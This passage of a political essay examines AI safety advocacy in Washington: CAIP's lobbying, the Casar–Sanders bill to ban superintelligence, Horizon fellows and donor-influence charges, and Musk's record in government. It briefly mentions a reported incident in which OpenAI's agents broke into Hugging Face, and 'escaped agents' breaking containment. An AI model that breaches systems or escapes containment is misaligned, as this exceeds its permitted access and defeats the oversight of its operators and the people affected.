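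The heap answer is fair, but an advocate can't use it to decide when to stop. A single dinner with Moskovitz is clearly networking, but taking his money for a decade, petitioning to make him president and asking that he become AI czar if he loses look much more like Ngo's pattern, even if each step seems harmless to the people taking it.

The deepest disagreement was with a reader who thought neither of Ngo's remedies would work. The reader argued that competent leaders with no special understanding of the danger wouldn't do enough, and that a broader, more respectable movement would just spread influence among people with the wrong priorities. Success would need something much closer to "our" people in power. Ngo thought a mistaken view of how likely doom was had pushed such readers toward seeking power. He added that biases of this kind lead people to overrate plans that give them power.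 The reader replied that his strategy came from his model of how AI would go wrong, and that his own biases pushed him away from seeking power. He wanted any power his side gained to come with limits on its use, and found power without such limits "suspicious and icky".

I find it hard to see how either could have won this exchange, because

 each could explain the other's position as a product of bias. A recruiter can still take something from the reader's condition about limits. Neither the Musk petition nor the Moskovitz draft spelled out what its man must not do with his influence once he had it.

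### Four hundred meetings

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress directly for about two years before closing in 2025. It spoke openly about catastrophic risk and wanted a licensing system for the most advanced AI, with independent auditors to evaluate models, tighter hardware security, changes to liability law and emergency powers for the government. It knew this was ambitious, so it also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

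Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and ran eight briefings that reached over 150 aides. They also held a demonstration day, where safety researchers from around the country showed some of the risks to aides and to Representative Bill Foster of Illinois.

CAIP's executive director argued that the movement had spent too much on finding good policies and too little on selling them. He expressed the value of its policy work roughly as

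value = Q × P,

where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. To put invented numbers on this, suppose Q is 0.8 and P is 0.05. More research that raises Q to 0.9 adds 0.005 to the value, while more lobbying that raises P to 0.10 adds 0.04, or eight times as much. The formula leaves out the chance that clumsy advocacy makes a good idea unpopular, and if the policy is harmful, more advocacy only does more harm.

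He thought P was low because an idea's chances depend on who gains from it. AI companies want reliable systems, so they will often adopt a good technical safety method without much prompting. But they will fight a good regulation, because it takes money or freedom from them. Politicians therefore need to know that a bill has enough support to win before they spend effort on it. For this reason, he thought policies needed political champions, and he counted campaign donors among the people whose support could reassure one, so even appealing directly to Congress can involve donors.

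Congressional aides also have very little time. He imagined one who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy, which leaves 500 hours for technology and telecoms. Twenty topics within that area get 25 hours each. If AI is one of the topics and has 25 competing proposals, each proposal gets

3,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 20 ÷ 25 = 1 hour a year.

He thought the aide might have 20 or 30 minutes, after interruptions, to think about any one AI safety proposal. A champion helps because real aides don't divide their time equally. If a member of Congress decides that AI matters, the aide will make the time.

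Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office and another that protected the financial independence of safety officials. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of one on screening DNA orders. It also backed two candidates who had promised to prioritise AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later questioned AI company chiefs about their security commitments in words that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. A former employee, asked whether this work had made a difference, said CAIP didn't really know. It had spent much of its time building relationships that might have produced results later.

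CAIP closed because it ran out of money. The former employee partly blamed CAIP itself, saying it had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, failed to agree on a direction and lost two founding staff early. But he also thought funders had set too high a bar. By his count, less than 3% of AI safety money went to advocacy, and AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. The big funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, so they may have favoured the kind of work they knew. American tax law also made fundraising harder, because gifts to lobbying groups like CAIP aren't deductible and many foundations can't make them.

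These figures come from someone who had just lost his job because of the shortage he was describing, and they predate the tens of millions that Anthropic and others have since put into AI politics. But CAIP's closure shows that persuading Congress needs donors too. LPE Project, a left-leaning site on law and political economy, makes a similar point about Yudkowsky, whose research institute had early backing from the billionaire Peter Thiel. Advocates who favour persuasion ask donors to pay for the argument, while recruiters ask them to wield power themselves.

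### A congressman and a book

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is the best example so far of open persuasion working. Mowshowitz reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone could buy, convinced him of the risk. Representative Brad Sherman of California has held up a copy at a congressional hearing and recommended it.

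In late September 2026, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that includes much of what Yudkowsky wants. It would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, their definition of superintelligence covers both AI that outperforms humans in most domains and AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

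It is unclear how much of this the book caused. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congressman Greg Casar called the news "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. He then led a letter demanding information from OpenAI, which more than two dozen House Democrats signed, according to his office. When he and Bernie Sanders announced their plan for a ban on 3 September, the announcement cited the break-in, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic several days later, so his resignation can't explain the plan, though it may explain some of the attention the plan received.

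The break-in can't explain everything either. A lawmaker who had only read about escaped agents might ask for independent testing and oversight, as Casar did in July. By September he was making a broader argument. In an interview published by WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he compared competition with China to a race that no one can win because the finish line is at the edge of a cliff. That argument is about superintelligence itself and resembles the book's. Perhaps he took the argument from the book, and the break-in prompted him to make it. Mowshowitz thinks so too, but he admires Yudkowsky's approach and so has reason to like this explanation.

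Senator Sanders's change of mind is harder to explain. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, whose hosts think fears of extinction are a distraction from harm to workers, Nathalie Maréchal said she had asked around Washington what caused it and nobody seemed to know. In announcing the bill, his office gave the reason that the leaders of the AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology. If that is his real reason, their admissions helped persuade him.

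Soares's meetings with Congress show the same mixture of causes. He told a reporter that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. At the Washington meeting that grew from one member to about six, he had the impression that they were asking basic questions for the first time. Advocacy probably got him the appointment, and public alarm probably brought the other members.

Some of the interest predates both the book and the break-in. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in the summer of 2025 at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. She may have been flattering him, but she was willing to say it on the record.

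Coxon seems to have moved more lawmakers in a week than any advocate had in years. He was neither rich nor a friend of the president, and he quit his job before telling the public that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, describes lawmakers as "jolted awake" by him. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of lawmakers from both parties are promoting proposals, and quotes a policy adviser who said that most politicians had never heard from an actual researcher before. A warning is more believable when the person giving it has given something up to do so, so a billionaire with AI shares may be a less convincing messenger.

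### Attention without a law

This attention has not yet produced a federal law. The same report found little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass one, and Gold's sources thought only one bill had a chance before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, are working on it with the Republican majority leader, John Thune. The bill would have developers test models with government experts for dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, which is far less than Casar and Sanders want. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz saw almost no substantive government response by mid-September, despite an appeal from more than 1,300 computer scientists.

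President Trump is the largest obstacle to this approach. When asked, he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he later told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. His position is the best remaining argument for recruiting donors and tech figures, since persuading several hundred legislators achieves little if the president vetoes what they pass. But it is equally an argument for persuading voters before 2028, and ARI had already hoped that Musk would advise Trump.

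Public persuasion may also split the parties. One reader who later reviewed Ngo's essay judged it basically irrelevant for this reason. The reviewer argued that Americans are so thoroughly divided into two political camps that any prominent issue will become partisan unless the country changes how it votes. If so, advocates face a trade-off between making AI prominent enough for laws to pass and keeping both parties willing to vote for them. CAIP had responded to this worry by building relationships with offices in both parties, and its former employee pointed out that AI was going to enter politics whatever advocates did.

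Politicians' responses in September were mixed. Cruz called the danger "scary stuff", and Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI. Mowshowitz reprints a viewer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI at which every senator present, from both parties, seemed to want new legislation quickly. That account may overstate the Senate's support, because the viewer was plainly delighted and a hearing attracts senators who already care. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans elsewhere in the Capitol who trusted the technology, distrusted the companies and dismissed the warnings as a money grab.

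Ngo predicted this reaction, and it met even people who weren't seeking office. Mowshowitz replies that AI companies discourage their current employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can speak, which would make little sense if the warnings were marketing. This is a good defense of the employees but a weaker one of the chief executives, who have kept their jobs.

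### People as levers

Ngo's practical objection to controlling people is that it will probably backfire. There is also a moral objection, which would hold even if the plan worked. Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and a recruiter who wants Musk or Moskovitz mainly for his influence over others seems to come close to doing that.

People can use each other without treating each other merely as means. A voter uses a senator to get a law passed, and the senator uses the voter to stay in office, but neither wrongs the other. An advocate persuades honestly when he gives the reasons that move him and leaves the other person free to refuse. He treats someone merely as a means when his plan depends on that person not knowing something. One rough test is whether the plan would still work if that person read it.

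By this test, the two public campaigns do fairly well. Kuperman published his case for drafting Moskovitz where Moskovitz could read it. He wrote that he expected Moskovitz to lose and listed the benefits that might follow if he did. ARI published its hope that public debate would shape Musk's thinking. Either man could say no. A friend who steered dinner conversations toward AI for years on a safety group's instructions would fail the test, even if everything he said about AI was true.

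Even when a petition is public, the people who sign it risk far less than the person they want to run. If Moskovitz ran and lost, he would give up money, privacy and perhaps a year of his life, while the signers would give up a few minutes. They may still be right to ask, but they should weigh his losses as heavily as their own.

Lobbying has its own doubtful methods. CAIP's executive director advised advocates to win time with politicians by holding happy hours or fundraisers, hiring lobbyists who knew them personally, or giving talks on a "fun" related topic that would draw aides who were bored, tired or depressed. An aide who came for a talk on AI and music might feel tricked on learning that the hosts' real subject was extinction, though most people in Washington would see nothing wrong with these methods. CAIP's best defence is that anyone could have looked up its publicly stated purpose.

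Other groups have been less direct. The former CAIP employee wrote in 2025 that no remaining advocacy organisation was fully focused on catastrophic risk and described it as such, rather than in "more immediately palatable language". An advocate who worries about cyberattacks can honestly discuss them with a senator. But if the advocate's main worry is extinction, and they say so to donors and on forums their colleagues read, the senator understands their aims less accurately than their funders do. A reporter will eventually compare what the advocate tells each audience, as reporters have already done in stories about donor-funded staff.

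Donors also sometimes hear more than the public because, as the same employee explained, much advocacy has to stay private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge. An office negotiating over a bill has good reason to keep its conversations confidential. The employee offered to connect anyone considering a gift of $100,000 or more with a personal adviser, and suggested that smaller donors share recommendations in an informal group. None of this shows that advocates tell donors one thing and the public the opposite, but it does mean that donors are in the best position to check what advocates say in private.

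Holly Elmore, who campaigns publicly for a pause in AI development, said in 2023 that many EA institutions didn't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could jeopardise their influence with AI companies. If she is right, insiders' access gives funders a reason to hold back public advocacy, a drawback that supporters of insider strategies rarely consider. Her claim was about access to companies, but a donor with access to a president would face the same temptation.

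The former CAIP employee's account of CAIP's closure partly answers her, though he wasn't responding to her. He began it believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but came to think this was too strong. He found that few ruled it out, but many feared that a poor campaign would make AI partisan, lock in a flawed law or use up politicians' patience. Funders with those fears would reject many of the same applications as funders protecting their access.

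The two explanations predict different responses to a well-run campaign for a pause. Funders worried about quality would pay for it, while those worried about access would still refuse. One suggestive case is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and takes no money from AI companies. In September 2026 it held a public assembly where Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). This fits Elmore's explanation, since the institute had little access to lose and was willing to campaign in public, but one example can't rule out the other explanation.

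## The charge that donors are buying AI policy

People outside the movement often care less about which route AI safety advocates choose than about who pays for it. In October 2023 Politico investigated the staff and think tanks that Moskovitz and Tuna were funding through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Critics still quote the resulting article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

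The critics' strongest argument holds even if nobody takes bribes or secret instructions. Congress has to write rules for a new industry, and few of its own staff understand the technology. Suppose a senator takes advice from a fellow in her office, hears testimony from a think tank expert and reads a report from another think tank, and all of them depend on the same funder. They may be honest and competent, but she has heard from a narrower range of people than she thinks. If the funder also has ties to companies the rules would govern, and the advice would suit those companies, she ought to know this before she votes.

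Politico found many ties linking Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was once her brother Dario's roommate.

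### The Horizon fellows

The best-known part of the investigation was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays people with technical expertise to spend a year or two in a government office or think tank. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By autumn 2023 more than a dozen fellows were at work. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had just proposed licensing companies that build advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for two congressional committees and for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

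Politico asked the congressional offices what their fellows did:

| Office | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan; the senator makes his own decisions |
| Heinrich | The fellow always works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Rounds | No reply |
| Young | The fellow has little to do with AI and mostly supports the senator's work on a biotechnology commission |
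| House Science Committee | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's own AI priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee has since hired him or her full-time |

According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Nobody in the article accused Horizon of breaking it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected on ethical grounds. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers where their backers could gain.

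Politico established who paid the fellows, where they were placed and that their job was real legislative work. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would be drafting legislation and educating members of Congress, and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI showed at least two of them there. The headline implied more than this, but Politico didn't identify any provision that a fellow had written to help OpenAI or Anthropic, or any bill that a fellow had steered in their favor.

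The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Within days, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" across the capital. "Covertly" is too strong for a programme that published its fellows' biographies, where Politico had found the OpenAI job. By Lazzaro's own figures, five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows.

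David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a stronger complaint. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a foundation to place foreign policy experts in Congress. A senator might know that Horizon paid her fellow but not that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon.

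The clearest example of someone in this network pushing a particular policy is Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to members of another donor's policy network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on AI risk. Its spokesman said that the proposal wasn't final and that the money hadn't influenced RAND's recommendations. The grant probably didn't produce the proposal, which was already circulating that month, but the secrecy understandably looked bad.

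### Does the money bring control?

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even while it was incubating the programme. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They and the prospective hosts then interview each other, and if both agree to the match, Horizon pays the fellow's salary, usually $105,000 a year. The fellow and the host decide what to work on. Zwetsloot also said Horizon turns away donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes.

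Much of the defence against this charge holds up. The Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that by 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. It also reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. They would be unlikely to do so if they were under orders to promote those arguments and heavy regulation.

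The denial about selection is less convincing. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Still, a funder that recruits people who share its worries can influence the advice senators get without telling fellows what to say.

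Horizon also looks less financially independent than Zwetsloot suggested. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy would be one of several funders, and Horizon did have others. But he didn't answer when Politico asked what share of the money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. A donor that large seldom has to give instructions, because everyone can work out what would happen if it stopped giving.

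Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that encourages people to donate, says every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. An initial grant can therefore influence government for much longer than a year. Fellows who stay in policy may also soon be looking for work at think tanks with the same funder, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with that funder.

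### Did the fellows' work help the linked companies?

The Washington Examiner looked at export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support because they worry about China's weak research guardrails and military use of AI. One Horizon fellow supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican with a fellow in his office, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

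This is the critics' best example, because OpenAI and Anthropic buy a great many chips and could well benefit from getting them first. (Altman has argued that American firms aren't short of high-end chips, which would make the benefit smaller.) But Banks's office was already writing letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's about Nvidia's dealings with China, and national security hawks wanted export controls for their own reasons. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are also likely to be planning AI bills already, so some would have introduced them whoever paid their staff. Showing that the fellow made a difference would require drafts, emails or a colleague's account, and nobody has published any.

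Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Politico a clearer account of how the companies could gain from licensing. She said only a few companies could meet the requirements of a licensing regime. The others would drop out, and the leaders, including the two with ties to Open Philanthropy, would face less competition. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve those they are meant to restrain. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend its entire revenue.

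Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources and would give smaller ones an advantage, since the smaller ones wouldn't have to comply. SB 1047's $100 million threshold followed the same logic. Under such a rule, the start-up in the example would pay nothing until it tried to train a model big enough to challenge the leaders. So Levine can be right about small companies in general while Raji is right about the few that are trying to catch up. How much a licence holds those few back depends on their other costs. A $20 million fee adds a fifth to the cost of a $100 million model but only 2% to that of a $1 billion model. For the larger model, a slow or biased regulator would probably protect the leaders more than the fee would.

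The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whereas the OpenAI money, Levine pointed out, was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Congress never passed the licensing plan. If OpenAI's leaders had been counting on strict rules to protect them from competition, its president would have had little reason to fund Leading the Future.

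### Extinction and present harms

Raji also feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from what AI systems already do, such as spreading misinformation, entrenching bias and weakening privacy and copyright. That concern applies whether or not anyone makes money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. Civil rights groups held their own briefing in the Capitol that autumn, but Raji said the safety network had more money and was far better coordinated.

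RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. That is true of analysts, but a congressional aide with an hour a year for each proposal probably can't do both, so the worry about attention is reasonable. It is harder to show that policymakers would have done more about present harms without the safety donors. Genevieve Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, points out that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 leaves out algorithmic bias, environmental damage and the privacy of adults. Extinction isn't among the framework's seven priorities either, and David Sacks, one of its main architects, is among the fiercest critics of AI safety donors. Bias can evidently drop off the agenda without Open Philanthropy's influence, but safety donors could still have drawn some attention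 away from present harms in 2023, when senators were hearing about AI for the first time.

### Fear as a business strategy

Sacks made the best-known accusation from the right. In October 2025, while serving as Trump's AI czar under ethics waivers, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Clark had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was going (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

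Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Dario Amodei also publicly rejected the accusation and stressed his common ground with Vice President Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). These replies may have been good politics, but agreement on other subjects doesn't show that Anthropic has nothing to gain from regulation.

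There are better answers to Sacks. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, and it is hard to believe that one company was behind most of them. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent $26 million. Clark also opposes licensing, which fits badly with a plan to capture the regulators. But Anthropic funds safety-minded political groups, so it is fair to ask which rules it wants and whom they would hurt. Clark's sincerity doesn't settle this, because a person can be frightened of AI and still favour rules that suit his company.

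By autumn 2026 the attacks had widened from one company to effective altruism (EA) as a whole. Sacks, who had left his formal AI role, was attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that a White House memo called the movement alarmist and globalist, and that the Defense Department's official accounts posted a slogan setting Americanism against it. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports that Trump promised people would soon find out whom the critics of AI were working for.

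Some activists tried to supply the evidence. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* claims that effective altruists had planned the wave of alarm that followed the Hugging Face break-in. The student paper traces grants, old jobs and personal relationships between the groups involved, and counts an account on an EA forum opened in 2015 as one of the links. It also has Jaan Tallinn leading the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads. The larger weakness is that a handful of donors fund most of this field. Almost any two AI safety groups will have a funder in common whether or not they have ever planned anything together, so shared funding is poor evidence of a plot. (It is quite good evidence for the milder complaint that too few people pay for the field.)

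In April 2026 the newsletter The Dossier gave a more substantial example. It accused effective altruists of setting up Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, as a fake grassroots organisation. According to the newsletter, NBC News confirmed that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded the group, and the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Sacks and Musk both spread the story. The Dossier is openly partisan, and the center's staff are free to start a group of their own. But conservatives who thought Humans First was a spontaneous movement would have had good reason to feel misled.

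EA's defenders have mostly answered by explaining the movement. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired it, first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good reason to admire the movement's health work, but critics of its influence on AI policy could accept the figure without changing their argument.

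### Refusing AI billionaires' money

On the left, the same suspicion starts from concern about corporate power. In August 2026 Greg Casar urged Democrats to refuse support from the AI industry and predicted that the super PAC Leading the Future would become as toxic as AIPAC, according to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*. He was then criticizing "AI billionaires that are lobbying for no regulation", which excludes donors who want more of it. At the end of September, after OpenAI's president said he had no plans to give the super PAC more money, Casar called on Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money", Common Dreams reports, without exempting billionaires who, like him, want more regulation.

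Read literally, that would cover Amodei's donations and perhaps Moskovitz's, since he holds Anthropic shares, but Casar probably still meant the industry's super PAC.

Other critics on the left treat both sides' money alike. In *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, Goldstein (2026) argues that the five members of the AI commission set up by House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries received outsized support that seems intended to shape the party's policy. One of them, Ted Lieu, also appears in the Stanford Review's account, as a recipient of Anthropic money who introduced an AI "kill switch" bill two days after news of the break-in. Both suspect Lieu of serving AI donors, but Goldstein, a left-wing reporter, worries that industry will write weak rules, while the Review, a right-wing student paper, worries that EA will impose strict ones.

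The commission also shows that donations don't always predict what a member will support. Another member, Valerie Foushee, joined Casar in August to introduce a bill that her donors presumably didn't want, which would tax the AI giants to pay for public jobs. But suspicion about donors' influence will carry more weight in the next Congress. Birenbaum (2026) reports in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* that, with Democrats taking control, Casar will again lead a caucus of more than 100 members and will meet Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, every week.

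### Why the charge sticks

Stretton argues that the fellows' position is a problem even if nobody proves they abused it, just as a judge must step aside from her brother's trial even if she would have ruled fairly. Horizon's defenders can correctly say that no one has caught a fellow steering a bill, but that doesn't answer his objection. Nor can they prove that the fellows made no difference, since no one knows what Blumenthal's or Banks's office would have done without them. Those offices said nothing, and Horizon said nothing about its funding, so readers were left to rely on what they already believed about billionaires.

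Fuller disclosure would help. Skaggs wanted the public to know where fellows really came from, and an office could do that by naming both the fellowship and its main funders. Stretton's remedy would do more harm. If fellows had to avoid every subject that interests their funder, a donor worried about AI could pay for experts on almost anything except AI. The rule would also restrict programmes that nobody considers sinister. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices over 11 years, and one of them helped to write an antitrust report on digital markets, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its founder copied the idea from a health foundation that pays for medical professionals to work in Congress and is presumably interested in health policy.

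Congress takes these fellows because it has so few AI experts of its own. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff, told Transformer that aides come to him saying only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Horizon's best defence is that such an aide would otherwise turn to a lobbyist. But an office with so little expertise cannot check a fellow's advice, which is a reason to worry about who pays the fellow.

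Congress used to have its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports for committees over 23 years under a board balanced between the parties. Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, and one advocate of reviving it thinks a modern version would need about $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute welcomes the privately funded fellows but asks why Congress, which has the money and the authority, doesn't hire such people itself. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, though, and few politicians want to tell them otherwise.

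## Whether a sympathetic insider acts: Musk and others since 2023

The fellows whose influence worries the critics were mostly junior staff, whereas Elon Musk worked closely with the president in the early months of 2025, after a decade of warning about AI. Both the Musk petition and the Moskovitz draft assume that someone who shares the fear of AI will use his influence to act on it. Musk's record is the closest thing to a test of that assumption.

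In November 2024, Musk looked like an excellent choice to carry AI safety into government. He had backed SB 1047 and helped pay for Trump's victory. According to Transformer, he put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction at 10 to 20%.

### What Musk did with his access

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Transformer found almost no sign of Musk in AI policy. He didn't appear to have posted about the subject since the election. He was busy with "government efficiency" and quarrels with foreign leaders, while the AI jobs went to people who doubted the case for regulation. Sriram Krishnan, the new AI policy adviser, had just left Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned hard against AI rules. Michael Kratsios, returning to the White House to run its science office, had close links to Peter Thiel, another sceptic. Transformer called this close to a worst-case scenario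 for AI safety.

Some of that evidence is weak. An official's former employer or powerful friend is a poor guide to what the official will do, and Musk could have argued privately for other people and lost. Transformer was trying to shame him into acting, so it had little reason to look for signs that he had already tried.

But its main complaint holds up on Musk's own numbers. Take the low end of his range, a 10% chance of extinction. If a few months of his attention could have cut that risk by a thousandth of its size, the expected saving would have been

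0.1 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives.

It is hard to think of a cut to the federal budget that compares. (He might have replied that no adviser could reduce the risk even that much.)

Voters seemed to want Musk to work on AI policy. Transformer cited polling by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter AI policy, in which 62% wanted the administration to focus on Musk's AI proposals and 11% preferred those of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Among Republicans, 76% preferred Musk's views and 81% wanted him to spend "significant time" on AI policy. It isn't clear what respondents were endorsing, since ARI's own analyst had admitted that Musk had few specific proposals. Many were probably reacting to the pollster's description of his views, or to Musk himself. Still, the poll suggests that pushing for safety wouldn't have lost him much support among Trump's voters.

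When Musk did speak up about AI, he was often talking about a rival. The day after the inauguration, Trump announced Stargate, a plan to build up to $500 billion worth of data centres for OpenAI, and Musk posted that its backers didn't have the money. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had tried to block an OpenAI data-centre deal in the United Arab Emirates unless his company, xAI, was included.

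He left government at the end of that month and within days fell out with Trump over the president's tax and spending bill. Musk was willing to defy the president in public, but his objection was that the bill would add to the deficit. The version that had just passed the House would also have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, a provision that safety advocates were fighting and that the Senate later removed.

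By 2026 Musk and Trump were on good terms again. That May, Trump dropped an AI order a few hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have set up a voluntary system in which companies gave the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* relays a Washington Post account that calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the former AI czar David Sacks changed Trump's mind. X-Risk Daily and others repeated the account.

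Musk's part in that story is doubtful. Politico credited a call from Sacks. Musk wrote that the claim was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. A September report by The Wall Street Journal, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, also named only Sacks. Trump's refusal to sign the May order shouldn't count against Musk unless better evidence turns up.

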